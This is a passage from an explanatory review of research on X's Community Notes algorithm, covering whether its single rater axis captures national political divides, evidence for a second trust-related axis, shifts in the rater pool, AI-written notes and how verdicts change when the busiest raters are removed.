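| Spain | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.787 | 0.855 |
| United Kingdom | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.793 |
| United States | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report an average of 0.808 for the main national divide, close to the American figure. On average, the axis therefore captures a country's main political divide about as well as it captures party in the United States, even though the method was developed and tested on Americans.

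That division differs by country. In France it is mostly left against right, and the anti-elite scale predicts little by itself. In Argentina the anti-elite scale predicts far better than left-right position. It also appears to predict better in Israel and Mexico, but the differences there are small enough that the uncertainty in the estimates matters.

The study describes the axis as having an anti-elite component in Japan and Brazil. On its maps of those countries, the line that best separates the two kinds of note tilts towards the anti-elite scale. The AUC figures support this only weakly. In Japan, adding the anti-elite scale to the left-right scale makes no difference to the AUC. In Brazil, it raises the AUC from 0.726 to 0.767, but the main national divide has an AUC of 0.831, so something else in Brazilian politics seems to matter as well.

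The division can also depend on current issues. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) mapped who retweeted which politicians in nine countries during 24 hours of September 2022. In eight of them, the main divide was between left and right. In the ninth, Germany, people who retweeted the Left Party were on the same side as people who retweeted the far-right AfD, because both parties opposed the government's position on the war in Ukraine. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures for Germany, which come from a different period and a different kind of data, the left–right dimension predicts better than the anti-elite one, although both together predict best.

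All 13 rows describe a single worldwide axis. Notes under right-leaning posts had negative factors in every country, although the fit had no information about countries and, because the sign is arbitrary, could in principle have put the Spanish left on the same side as the American right. The study's explanation is that many people rate notes from more than one country. Of those who had rated at least one Japanese note, 59.6% had also rated an American one, whereas only 7.3% of those who had rated an American note had also rated a Japanese one. Engaging across countries is unusual on the platform, since Falkenberg and colleagues found that very few users interacted with politicians from more than one country.

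American notes thus link the countries, much as long-serving senators link one Congress to the next in NOMINATE. Most Japanese raters' positions reflect their opinions of some American notes as well as Japanese ones. If raters abroad lost interest in American politics, that link would weaken, and the meaning of the axis in Japan could change without any change in Japanese opinion.

### Election notes and football notes

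If the axis is political, bridging should publish fewer notes on political subjects, because raters on its two sides seldom agree about them. This happened around four recent elections, in data covering the month before each vote and the week after it.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
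| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The American gap is the widest, but the gaps aren't strictly comparable. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti identified election notes by keywords, and the British list includes words as broad as "England", "tax" and "economy", which may have diluted the effect there. The figures also don't measure how many accurate notes stayed hidden. Election notes might be worse on average, since people have more reason to write bad ones.

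Among American notes more generally, X published 6.0% of those that mention leading politicians or parties and 39.0% of those about scams. Quality seems to help, as X published 21.3% of American notes that cite a professional fact-check. But the model doesn't require notes to be accurate, and the study concludes that a true note on a divisive subject may stay hidden as long as the subject remains divisive.

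The axis also affects notes that have nothing to do with politics. X had published a note on 18.5% of the non-political posts in the study, against 11.9% of the political ones. Scams and doctored images probably explain much of the difference, since almost everyone objects to them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest another possible reason, using football as an example. An axis learned mostly from political notes measures people's politics, not which team they support. Supporters of one club can come from both ends of that axis, so the algorithm would treat their approval of a note as agreement between opponents. On most subjects, the algorithm in practice looks for agreement between people who usually disagree about politics.

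### Testing for a second axis

None of these comparisons can reveal a division that the single axis leaves out. Andreou and Sirivianos looked for one by fitting models with zero, one, two or three factors for each rater and note. They held out 2% of the ratings from each fit and measured the root mean squared error of its predictions for those ratings (the square root of the average squared error).

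| Number of axes | Held-out error | Improvement from the last axis added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | – |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.0687 |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.0185 |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.0008 |

These figures come from the 55.7 million usable ratings in X's release of 5 July 2026. The rest of their study uses the 212.9 million ratings of the June release, on which the errors for zero, one and two axes were 0.3759, 0.2936 and 0.2784. X keeps only its newest release online and had replaced the June file before they completed the fit with three axes.

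The second axis reduces the error by 6.0%, about a quarter of the first axis's reduction. Its contribution ranged from 0.015 to 0.030 across five random choices of which ratings to hold out, so that choice doesn't explain it. The pilot team had rejected a second factor that reduced its error by about 4%, although the two teams may not have measured error the same way.

A second axis can account for much of the variation in note factors without reflecting real disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos showed this by shuffling the ratings at random, so that each person had still rated the same notes but the scores no longer meant anything. A model with two axes predicted the held-out ratings no better than a model with none, yet its axes split the variation in note factors 50% to 50%. The 57.4% to 42.6% split in the real data is therefore not, by itself, strong evidence for a second axis. A fitted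 model spreads variation across all its axes even when the ratings are noise, so the 200 dimensions in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) don't imply 200 kinds of disagreement. That study used them to measure in detail how similar raters are, and it dropped the penalties that guard against fitting noise.

The tiny gain from a third axis is harder to interpret because the error is an average over all subjects, and a division that matters for only a few can hardly affect it. If a third axis halved the squared error on 1% of the ratings and did nothing for the rest, the overall error would fall by about 0.0007, which is roughly the improvement in the table. The result rules out a third division that matters across the whole system, but there could still be an intense one over a small subject.

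Two axes still fail to explain 59% of the squared error left by the intercepts. Some of that error must come from carelessness, mood and misreading, and some may come from disagreement that is too local for a worldwide model to learn.

### Predicting opinions on subjects the model has not seen

The second axis might reflect a note's subject instead of the raters' views, for example if COVID notes differ from other notes in some way that a second number can capture. To test this, Andreou and Sirivianos removed all notes about COVID and vaccines and all notes about Ukraine and Russia, then fitted two axes to 45.9 million ratings on eight other subjects. Each rater's position was therefore calculated without any ratings of notes on the excluded subjects.

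They kept those positions fixed. For each subject among the excluded notes, they used half of the ratings to estimate where the notes belonged, then tried to predict the other half.

| Excluded subject | Error with no axis | Error with one axis | Error with two axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

A person's ratings on guns, scams or elections help predict how that person will rate a note about vaccines, and the second axis improves the prediction more than the first does. Shuffling the second-axis positions among the raters eliminated the improvement. The note's subject can't explain this result, because the raters' positions came from their ratings on other subjects. Differences in how controversial the notes are can't explain it either, because the model has to predict which people will like a note,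 not just that people will disagree about it.

This is the best evidence that the second axis captures something about people, but it is weaker evidence of what the axis captures. The first axis of this smaller fit resembled the first axis of the full fit, with a correlation of 0.63. Its second axis correlated about equally with both axes of the full fit, at 0.26 in absolute value. The two axes were also nearly equal in strength, so how the fit separates them is partly arbitrary. The combined improvement over having no axis, 0.113 for COVID and 0.101 for Ukraine, is therefore more reliable than its split between the first and second axes.

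### Is it trust in institutions?

Andreou and Sirivianos call the second axis institutional trust. They chose the name by sorting notes into ten subjects by keyword and looking at where each subject fell. Distance from zero on the first axis measures how strongly notes divide the political camps. On the second axis, subjects with a more negative average are further from zero.

| Subject | Notes | Average distance from zero, first axis | Average position, second axis | Published |
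|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 0.267 | −0.046 | 27.2% |
| Crypto | 4,183 | 0.253 | −0.024 | 22.2% |
| AI and technology | 42,665 | 0.284 | −0.056 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 0.307 | −0.195 | 12.6% |
| Guns | 11,640 | 0.431 | −0.034 | 11.3% |
| COVID and vaccines | 45,692 | 0.438 | −0.194 | 9.0% |
| Climate | 12,247 | 0.483 | −0.086 | 8.7% |
| Elections | 127,544 | 0.495 | −0.047 | 7.4% |
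| Immigration | 26,955 | 0.530 | −0.025 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 0.403 | −0.091 | 6.3% |

Immigration divides the political camps more than any other subject and lies close to zero on the second axis. COVID and Ukraine lie furthest from zero on that axis. On both subjects, people argue about whether to believe official sources as well as about policy. Notes about AI rarely divide raters by party, though this alone doesn't show that people agree about AI.

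The interpretation is plausible, but it rests on ten averages and a judgment about what the subjects have in common. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that they measured neither trust nor ideology. The keywords are mostly English and cover only 21% of the notes. Each note counts towards only the first subject it matches, so a note about Ukraine that mentions a president is counted under elections.

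The averages also don't show how notes spread within a subject. Notes on immigration, elections and guns vary almost entirely along the first axis. Notes on Israel and Gaza vary as much along the second axis as along the first, and trust in health agencies or official statistics doesn't seem an obvious explanation. Notes on Ukraine show a similar pattern, so the second axis might have as much to do with foreign policy as with trust.

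Nationality or language could also explain part of the second axis. X assigns raters to modelling groups by region, country or language, and among raters with at least 50 ratings, these groups explain 7.1% of the variation in second-axis positions, compared with 3.9% on the first axis. Leniency and political extremity together explain 9.6% of the second-axis variation. None of these shares is large, so the second axis is more than a side effect of any of these factors, but it isn't a clean measure of trust either.

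The notes people write give the label some indirect support. The model isn't given the authorship of notes, yet authors' positions correlate with those of their notes at 0.538 on the first axis and 0.358 on the second. The second axis therefore seems to reflect a lasting trait of contributors, though the correlation doesn't show that the trait is trust. Part of the correlation may also arise because people write and rate on the same subjects.

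### Notes that divide raters on the second axis

Andreou and Sirivianos took the 20% of notes that were least divisive on the first axis, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them into five groups by distance from zero on the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the group closest to zero and 11.7% of those in the group furthest from it.

Part of such a gap could arise because notes far out on the second axis get fewer ratings. With no minimum number of ratings, the published share falls from 45.8% to 2.7%, a ratio of 17 to 1. With a minimum of 100, the ratio is about 6 to 1. A minimum introduces its own bias, because publication brings a note more readers and ratings, but the gap appeared at all three minimums tested (20, 50 and 100 ratings).

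Fitting a second axis would not make X publish these notes. In the earlier example, Ann and Carl find the note helpful and Ben and Dora do not. With only the party axis, the note's intercept and factor are both zero. If the model adds a trust axis, with Ann and Carl at +0.8 and Ben and Dora at −0.8, the note's factor on that axis is 0.62. The model now records the division, but the note's intercept is still zero. The note stays hidden because the publication rule uses the intercept.

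The real data show the same pattern. In the one-axis fit, the average note intercept fell from 0.793 in the group closest to zero to 0.581 in the group furthest from it. In the two-axis fit, it fell from 0.801 to 0.563. These refits aren't on the same scale as X's 0.40 threshold, so only the decline matters. X's limit on the factor isn't responsible either, since the one-axis factors of these notes were smaller than average.

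A bridging system may even be right to hide such notes, because they divide people, though not by party. But with a single axis, X can't distinguish a note that one camp values and another rejects from a note that leaves everybody lukewarm. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open how a new rule should use that information. Requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the present rule, while requiring it across either axis would be looser. The looser rule is perhaps far too loose, because a note that only Democrats like could pass as long as both trusting and sceptical Democrats liked it.

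In the more worrying reverse case, a note looks like consensus because one side of the second division has too few raters, as in the toy pool with 85% trusting raters. The published analysis can't show whether this happens on X, because it sorts notes by distance from zero, which groups notes favored at one end of the axis with notes favored at the other. A simple test would be to compare publication rates at the two ends. A large difference would be a warning sign, though one end might just have better notes.

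Such a test would have to account for the position of zero. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that in a model with several axes, the position of zero is ambiguous on every axis because it can slide. Which notes count as far from zero on the second axis therefore depends partly on the penalties and on who is in the rater pool.

### Whose disagreements the model learns

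A rater who has scored thousands of notes influences the fit far more than one who has scored a dozen. In the June data, the busiest 1% of raters, fewer than 11,000 people, gave 23.1% of all ratings, or around 4,600 each. The busiest 10% gave 61.5%. The Gini coefficient was 0.718, on a scale where 0 means everyone rated equally often and 1 means one person did all the rating.

The pool also looks more divided among active raters. Across all 1.07 million raters, positions on the first axis form a single hump around zero, mainly because the penalties keep people with few ratings there. The roughly 600,000 raters with at least 50 ratings form two separate camps. On the second axis, raters spread gradually from one end to the other at every level of activity, without separate camps. The axes therefore mainly describe disagreements among committed raters. X publishes no information about who these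 people are, so outsiders cannot tell how well they represent the rest.

Some groups, by contrast, are too small to have much effect on the axes. Only 1,921 of the 2.33 million notes in the June data were in Greek script. On average, they were closer to zero than other notes on the first axis (0.279 against 0.388) and further from zero on the second (0.458 against 0.307). Greek raters may argue more about institutions and less about left and right, or the second axis may partly separate language communities.

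X had published 7.76% of the Greek notes and 10.85% of all notes, but the axes don't seem to be the cause of this gap. The typical Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for the typical note overall, and Andreou and Sirivianos calculated that the Greek rate would have been 11.68% with the usual spread of ratings per note. Of the ten language communities they examined, only Hindi stayed below the global rate after this adjustment, at 9.29%.

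### One axis or two

The two large studies seem to disagree because they tested different things. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti kept the model's single factor and tested which political scales could explain it. They conclude that the model reliably finds the main ideological divide in all 13 countries, even after allowing for attitudes to elites, but their method could not detect a division that the factor doesn't contain. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one factor could explain the ratings. They found that a second one helped, and conclude that one axis is too few.

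Andreou and Sirivianos compared their fits and found that the size of a note's factor in the one-axis model depended mostly on its distance from zero on the first axis (coefficient 0.791) and only slightly on its distance from zero on the second (0.185). X's single factor is therefore mainly the left–right axis, with a small contribution from the second axis. That would explain both the high AUC for national politics and some of the anti-elite component outside the United States.

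The anti-elite scale and the second axis may measure the same thing, but this is still a guess. The scale comes from experts' views of political parties, and the axis comes from the subjects of notes. A direct test would check whether the scale predicts notes' positions on the second axis in countries where the scale differs clearly from left and right, such as France and Argentina. A worldwide fit might also produce a second axis from national differences, if the main divide matches American politics less well in some countries than in others. Fitting each country separately could show whether a second axis remains.

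So the common description is roughly right for the United States but too narrow for a worldwide system. Each study also covers only one moment, March 2025 in one case and June 2026 in the other. Because the studies used different settings and scales, subtracting one's estimated positions from the other's would not measure axis drift. X replaces its public files, which makes it hard to reconstruct a series of past positions.

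## How the pool of raters forms and changes

The rater pool changes when people join, when they leave, and when those who stay start rating differently. X publishes each rating with a timestamp and a pseudonymous rater number, so outsiders can partly track all three changes. Two teams have repeatedly refitted the model to see how raters' positions changed. Their data run from July 2021 to May 2023, when the system was much smaller than it is now.

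### Joining and leaving

Raters are volunteers. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, by Mohammadi and colleagues, describes the programme's first four years and reports that applicants need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record under the platform's rules. They start by only rating notes and can write them once their rating impact reaches 5. This score rises when their rating of a note matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. Alimohammadi and colleagues add that writers lose the right to write notes if at least three of their five latest notes receive a not-helpful status.

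People with a low rating impact can't write notes, but they can still rate them. However, X filters raters before it calculates the scores, so many volunteers rate notes without influencing any verdict. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) ran the published model themselves and give figures for English-language notes in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*.

| | July 2021 to February 2022 | March to September 2022 |
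|---|---|---|
| People who rated notes | 6,155 | 12,813 |
| People left after filtering | 2,196 | 2,171 |
| Share left | 36% | 17% |

The number of people rating notes doubled, but the number whose ratings counted hardly changed, so an influx of raters doesn't necessarily enlarge that group. Many of the new raters had probably rated fewer than ten notes, and their ratings would have counted later.

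Departures are harder to see than arrivals because raters leave without resigning, and the files show only the date of their last rating. Someone who has been silent for three months may have quit or may have found few notes worth rating. Enrolment totals don't help, because they count everyone who has ever joined. The total was 1.1 million in March 2025 and, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, 1,407,713 a year later. It would have risen even if most of the early members had left.

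Much of the growth followed the programme's spread abroad. By December 2023 it was open to users in more than 60 countries, and Mohammadi and colleagues found notes in 103 languages. Only about 16% of note writers had written in more than one language. A comparable figure for raters would matter more, because raters who read notes in several languages link the language groups on the worldwide axis, but this one covers only writers.

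### The two camps after the rule change

On 28 February 2022 Twitter replaced the 84% rule with the bridging algorithm. It told raters in a banner that notes now needed agreement between people who had sometimes disagreed in the past. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it. They fitted the bridging model to both periods, even though Twitter hadn't used it in the first, so that they could measure both in the same way. Their sample has 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors, but contributors present in both periods are counted twice.

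Before the change, raters' positions on the polarity axis formed two separate humps, one for each camp. To see whether the humps moved closer together, the team fitted the model month by month and calculated a bimodality coefficient, for which values above 0.555 indicate two humps. The coefficient began to fall in March 2022 for both raters and notes. For raters, it was still above 0.555 at the end of the period, so the camps had become less distinct but had not merged.

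This measure suits comparisons over time because it depends only on the shape of the distribution, so reversing, stretching or shifting the axis doesn't change it. But how much people rate does affect the result. The penalties keep occasional raters close to zero, where they fill the gap between the camps, so a month with many occasional raters looks less divided even if opinions are the same.

This makes the team's other analysis valuable, since it doesn't use the factors. It treats contributors as points in a network and links a rater to a note writer if the rater's record with that writer is clear enough. The link is positive if the rater mostly found the writer's notes helpful and negative if the rater mostly didn't. A computer then searches for the division into two camps that minimizes the total number of negative links within camps and positive links between them.

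Some exceptions are unavoidable in any network, so the team also shuffled the signs at random and counted the exceptions that remained in the best division of the shuffled network. They define alignment as follows:

alignment = 1 − (exceptions in the real network / average exceptions in the shuffled networks)

An alignment of 1 would mean that the two camps explain every link, and 0 that they explain no more than chance. Alignment fell from 0.740 before the rule change to 0.649 after it. This means the real network had 26% as many links that didn't fit the two camps as a shuffled network did before the change, and 35% as many after it. Over the same time, the share of negative links, which the team calls antagonism, rose from 0.320 to 0.390.

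Contributors thus rejected each other's notes more often, but their rejections followed the division between the two camps less closely. A second division would have this effect, because people would begin to oppose members of their own camp on some subjects. Careless rating would have the same effect, and the two numbers aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Changed people or changed membership

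The number of raters doubled, so the camps might have become less distinct only because different people took part. Bertani and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis with a fixed pool of contributors who were active in both periods. If the change in membership were the whole explanation, the camps should stay equally distinct in this group.

The shift was smaller in the fixed pool but didn't disappear. The monthly bimodality coefficient fell there too. The team also compared the distributions of raters' positions before and after the change by finding the point on the axis where the shares of raters below it differed most. That gap was 12.8 percentage points for all raters and 9.0 for the fixed pool. For notes, it was 14.2 and 7.3 points. Unlike the bimodality coefficient, this gap also grows if the axis stretches or slides. Raters in the fixed pool also marked somewhat fewer notes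 helpful than before, and newcomers partly hid this in the full sample.

In the network analysis, removing the newcomers made the change larger. Alignment in the second period was 0.620 instead of 0.649, and antagonism was 0.446 instead of 0.390. So newcomers can't have caused the fall in alignment. But the first network still included everyone who rated in 2021 and then left. If the most loyal partisans were the ones who left, alignment would fall without anyone changing how they rate. A stricter test would restrict both networks to the same people.

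Even a perfectly fixed pool of raters wouldn't be enough to identify the cause, because the notes they rated changed. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, four days before the rule changed. In their 2026 refit, Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes on Ukraine lie unusually far out on the second axis, so a large number of them that spring could have weakened the division into two camps under either rule. Bertani and colleagues did not examine topics, and Twitter changed the rule for everyone at once, leaving no comparison group under the old one. Although the title of their paper makes a causal claim, they acknowledge that their data can't establish a cause.

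They favour the explanation that raters adapted to the new incentives, and the gradual decline is consistent with that. They suggest that negative ratings rose because marking a note unhelpful is an easy way to earn rating impact, since one obvious flaw is enough to justify the rating. This fits the dates badly, because Twitter introduced rating impact only in September 2022, the last month of their data.

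### Pressure to match the verdict

To study what happened after rating impact was introduced, Alimohammadi and colleagues refitted the model for every week from June 2022 to May 2023, using 1 October 2022 to separate the periods before and after. If raters want to match the verdict, those in the smaller camp have to change their ratings most, so that camp should appear to drift towards the larger one.

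Across all raters, the share on the majority's side of zero rose from 58.4% to 63.1%, and the average distance from zero among minority raters fell from 0.522 to 0.413. To see whether newcomers caused these changes, the team separated raters who were active before October 2022 from those who joined in the following three months. The table gives the share of each group on the minority's side during and after the rollout, calculated with two versions of the published code.

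| | 2022 code | 2025 code |
|---|---|---|
| Early raters | 31.4% → 24.8% | 30.8% → 27.8% |
| New raters | 50.3% → 49.5% | 48.8% → 49.6% |

Early raters moved towards the majority, while new raters stayed where they were. If the zero point had shifted, both groups would probably have moved, so this difference is better evidence that raters themselves changed than the figures for the whole pool are. The early raters' shift is in the same direction with both versions of the code, but it is less than half as large with the newer version.

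However, the conformity explanation doesn't fit the new raters well. They joined under rating impact and had to earn points before they could write notes, so they had at least as much reason to conform as the early raters. Yet about half of them were on the minority's side. Perhaps the early raters had learned to anticipate verdicts and the newcomers had not, or perhaps the early raters moved for some other reason.

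The same row of the table also has the clearest evidence that the pool's make-up changed. Only three in ten early raters belonged to the smaller camp, compared with five in ten newcomers, so growth in late 2022 made the pool more balanced along the learned axis. As the toy pool showed, unequal camp sizes are the kind of imbalance the algorithm already handles best.

Minority raters also changed what they rated. In the 12 weeks after the dividing line, the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters, but their total number of ratings did not fall. They kept rating while avoiding disputes, so a count of active raters would have missed the change. The pool became more one-sided on controversial notes, where a second viewpoint matters most.

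The strength of this finding depends on what counts as controversial. Alimohammadi and colleagues classified notes by topic with a word-based program and two language-model methods, and the program agreed with either of the others on only about 11% of notes. Their list of controversial topics included the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo. Still, under all three methods, raters as a whole turned away from controversial notes.

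The share of posts whose first note earned helpful status also diverged between controversial and other topics. Before October, it was about 6% for both. Afterwards, it was 12.6% for controversial topics and 19.9% for the rest. Twitter relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about the same time, which explains the overall rise but not the larger increase for other topics.

Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and the model's viewpoint term (rater factor × note factor) fell from 0.792 to 0.525. Conformity would explain this drop, because people who rate by the expected verdict rely less on their own viewpoint. But the model's average squared error in predicting the following week's ratings also rose, from 0.093 to 0.163. Ratings that follow the consensus should, if anything, be easier to predict, since the note intercept already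 represents the consensus.

New raters and new subjects would be expected to worsen the fit if they brought disagreements that the old axis couldn't represent. Many of both arrived in the autumn of 2022, when Twitter began showing notes to all its American users, Elon Musk bought the company, and the United States held midterm elections. Alimohammadi and colleagues say that their comparisons of topics are descriptive and don't identify the mechanism. The cause of the early raters' drift is also uncertain. Pressure to conform could explain it, but so could axis drift.

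### Weighting raters by their consistency

If rewarding agreement causes conformity, a platform could reward something else. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose to judge raters by how predictable they are, given their viewpoint. The method has three steps:

1. Fit the usual model.
2. For each rater, calculate the average squared difference between actual and predicted ratings.
3. Fit the model again, giving each rater a weight of 1 divided by that average.

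A rater with an average of 0.05 gets a weight of 20, and one with an average of 0.20 gets a weight of 5. Carl sits at −0.8 on the axis and rejects everything that Ann and Ben like, but he loses no weight because the model predicts those rejections, while someone who rates at random loses a lot of weight.

The team tested the method on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, predicting each week's ratings from those of earlier weeks. The median error fell by 28% but the mean error by only 6%, so typical ratings became much easier to predict while the largest errors remained. Better prediction of ratings doesn't show that the right notes would appear. The team also proved that, if people rate honestly, the method gives the most precise estimates of helpfulness among weighting schemes of this kind. They say it is a separate question whether the method would make people rate more honestly.

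The scheme protects minorities that the axis has learned but works against those the axis has missed. In the toy pool where 85% of raters trust official bodies and the axis records only party, the trust notes that please the majority have an average rating of 0.78. Trusting raters give these notes 0.9, which is 0.12 from the average, while sceptics give them 0.1, which is 0.68 from it. The sceptics therefore look erratic, even though their ratings are consistent.

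Suppose every rating also contains random noise with a variance of 0.05. A trusting rater then gets 2.7 times the weight of a sceptic, and the intercept of the popular trust notes rises from 0.28 to 0.35, so the method makes a false consensus look stronger. It would work as intended only if the model had enough axes to represent the sceptics' ratings as a viewpoint.

### The people and programs that write notes

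Raters can only rate what somebody has written, so a change among writers can shift the learned axis even if the rater pool stays the same. Researchers have studied writers more closely than raters, and figures for one group shouldn't be used to describe the other. More than 280,000 people had written a note by 2025, out of almost 1.3 million who had enrolled.

According to an analysis that the online publication Indicator reported in 2025, 63% of people who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024. In a typical month of 2024, between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least one note, and that number mostly declined in 2025.

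Retention may have declined partly because newcomers were disappointed when their notes weren't published. The analysis compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the publication threshold with those whose first note scored just below it, on the assumption that the notes were about equally good. Publication made people 5% more likely to write again. The share of notes that X published had fallen from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. The 5% effect is too small to explain most of the decline in retention, and the analysis had not yet passed peer review.

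If writers whose notes go unpublished give up, and notes on divisive subjects go unpublished most often, the supply of notes should gradually shift towards subjects on which the camps agree. The algorithm would then have less information about disagreement from which to learn the axis. This doesn't show that raters are leaving too, but the public files would allow the same calculation for raters, using the month of their first rating instead of the month of the first note.

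Since September 2025, AI accounts enrolled by developers have written some of the notes on X, but they cannot rate notes. By March 2026, the R Street Institute counted 24 active AI accounts. They had written 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total, and their monthly share had grown from 0.2% to 12.7%. People continued to write between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month, so the AI accounts had added to human output instead of replacing it.

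X published 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. On political subjects, it published 15.8% and 5.7%. AI accounts therefore make up a larger share of visible notes than of submitted ones. In early February 2026, Indicator put their share of helpful notes at about 23%, averaged over a week. Comparing the publication rates isn't quite fair to people, because 17.6% of human notes defend a post as not misleading. X never displays such notes, as Wack and Warren (2026) explain in *Fact-check?*, and AI accounts can't write them.

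The AI accounts don't rate notes, so they have no position on the axis as raters, but they affect it indirectly through the notes they write. Notes that both camps like carry little information about who disagrees with whom, so they do little to change the axis's direction. They might still change whose ratings count. Dissenting raters can pass the filter if they also rate enough uncontroversial notes, so a larger supply of such notes could keep some of these raters in the calculation.

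More notes also mean fewer ratings for each one. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), people and programs submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%, so the total number of ratings grew by only about 3%. The penalties pull the model's estimates for notes with few ratings towards zero, which makes a division that appears in those notes harder for the model to learn.

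### Whether the raters' politics have changed

Many people have left X for rivals such as Bluesky and Threads since Musk bought the company. If more of them were left-leaning than right-leaning, the rater pool may have shifted to the right. The repeated refits don't show whether it did, because the data for the later one end in May 2023 and neither refit matches the two camps to political parties.

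Some indirect evidence about the raters comes from whose posts get notes. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research showing that most early notes were on posts by people who seemed to lean liberal, and later research showing that Republicans' posts were more likely to receive notes than Democrats'. This shift could mean that contributors moved to the left, but it could also reflect a change in who posts misleading claims or in who still posts on X.

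Researchers could use the public ratings to test directly which side of the axis loses more raters, by taking everyone who rated regularly in 2022, finding their side, and counting how many each side had lost by 2024. To identify the sides, they could use notes on posts by members of Congress, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did when they found that about 95% of such notes fell on the side expected from the politician's party.

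Calculating that percentage for each year would also show whether the axis had become more or less partisan. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti calculated it for a single fit to all ratings up to March 2025. Bertani and colleagues and Alimohammadi and colleagues have series over time, but these measure how sharply raters divide, not how closely the division follows party. The axis could therefore have become more partisan while the division blurred, or less partisan while it sharpened, and we couldn't tell from the numbers published in these three studies.

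### A record that X overwrites

X doesn't publish the positions it calculated in the past, so every history of the axis is a reconstruction. One download should in principle be enough to make one, because each release contains ratings going back to 2021 and anyone can refit the model to the ratings made before a chosen date. But the result can depend heavily on the version of the code, as the figures for early raters show.

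When people delete notes or ratings, these disappear from all later data releases, so a file downloaded today doesn't contain exactly what X used in 2022. If people delete their contributions when they leave X, later files will undercount the people whose departure researchers want to measure.

X keeps only the newest release online, so nobody can now download the June 2026 file that Andreou and Sirivianos used for most of their study. The July release that replaced it had 55.7 million usable ratings, about a quarter of June's 212.9 million. The drop seems to have been temporary, since Wack and Warren counted 235.3 million ratings in the 1 October release, apparently before any filtering. Measuring the pool from the July file would therefore have shown a collapse in participation that probably never happened. Updates also stop at times without explanation, as Indicator found when it built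 a tracker for AI notes.

Researchers can protect themselves by keeping copies of the data. Wack and Warren list the size and checksum (a short code for checking whether two copies are identical) of every file they used, so others who already have a copy can verify it. Mohammadi and colleagues went further and published monthly files showing who rated whose notes, and how. Their archive covers January 2021 to January 2025, ending before the first AI accounts began to write.

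## What happens to verdicts when the raters are changed

Researchers can also use the public files to test the verdicts directly. They can delete some raters, rerun X's code and see which notes change status. They can compare the ratings a note receives before and after it becomes visible, since visibility brings in new raters, or simulate raters with known opinions. When a verdict changes in such a test, the cause may be a change in the axis, in the note's intercept, or just in the number of ratings.

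### Deleting the busiest raters

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2027), in *On the Vulnerability of Community Notes to Participation Concentration* (earlier titled *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*), tested how much verdicts depend on the most active raters. Their data contained 184 million ratings from about 1.3 million people between January 2021 and December 2025. They deleted every rating by the 10 most active raters, then by the top 100, and so on up to 10,000, and ran X's open-source code on the same notes each time. They switched off the lock that fixes a note's status after two weeks, so every note could get a new verdict.

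Without the ten busiest raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 visible notes (3.0%) lost their helpful status, and another 7,768 notes lost their not-helpful status. For larger deletions, the team calculated a Jaccard similarity, which is the number of notes that have a given status in both runs divided by the number that have it in at least one. Deleting 10,000 raters lowered it to 69% for not-helpful notes, the least stable group. This could mean that 31% of the notes lost the status and no others gained it, or that about 18% lost it and equally many gained it.

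Those 10,000 people are 0.77% of all raters (the paper's figure of 0.007% is a slip), but deleting them probably removed around a fifth of all ratings. In the June 2026 data of Andreou and Sirivianos, the busiest 1% of raters gave 23.1% of ratings. Nudo and colleagues report no comparison run in which they deleted the same number of ratings at random, so we can't tell whether the verdicts depend on these particular people or would change after any loss of that size.

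Some statuses may also change just because the code starts from random values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* reproduced X's verdicts, and its results differed from the real ones on 0.2% of notes, which gives a rough idea of how much error to expect in a rerun. Deleting ten raters changed at least 12,355 statuses, about 0.6% of the 2.2 million notes, so the deletion probably had a real but small effect.

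A busy rater can determine a note's verdict if nobody else from their side has rated it. The note that Ann, Ben, Carl and Dora all found helpful had an intercept of 0.48. Without Dora's rating, the intercept is still 0.47, because Carl is on the same side. It falls to 0.12 if Carl's rating is removed too. A busy rater may be the only one from their side on thousands of notes. Deleting busy raters can also affect notes they never rated, because the fit estimates everyone's position together. Andreou and Sirivianos add that the positions of occasional raters are less certain, so verdicts that rely on them are more vulnerable to noise.

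The deletions therefore change the number of ratings and the intercepts, and they may also turn the axis. The published results give only the statuses, so they don't separate these effects. Comparing the remaining raters' factors before and after a deletion would show whether the axis had turned.

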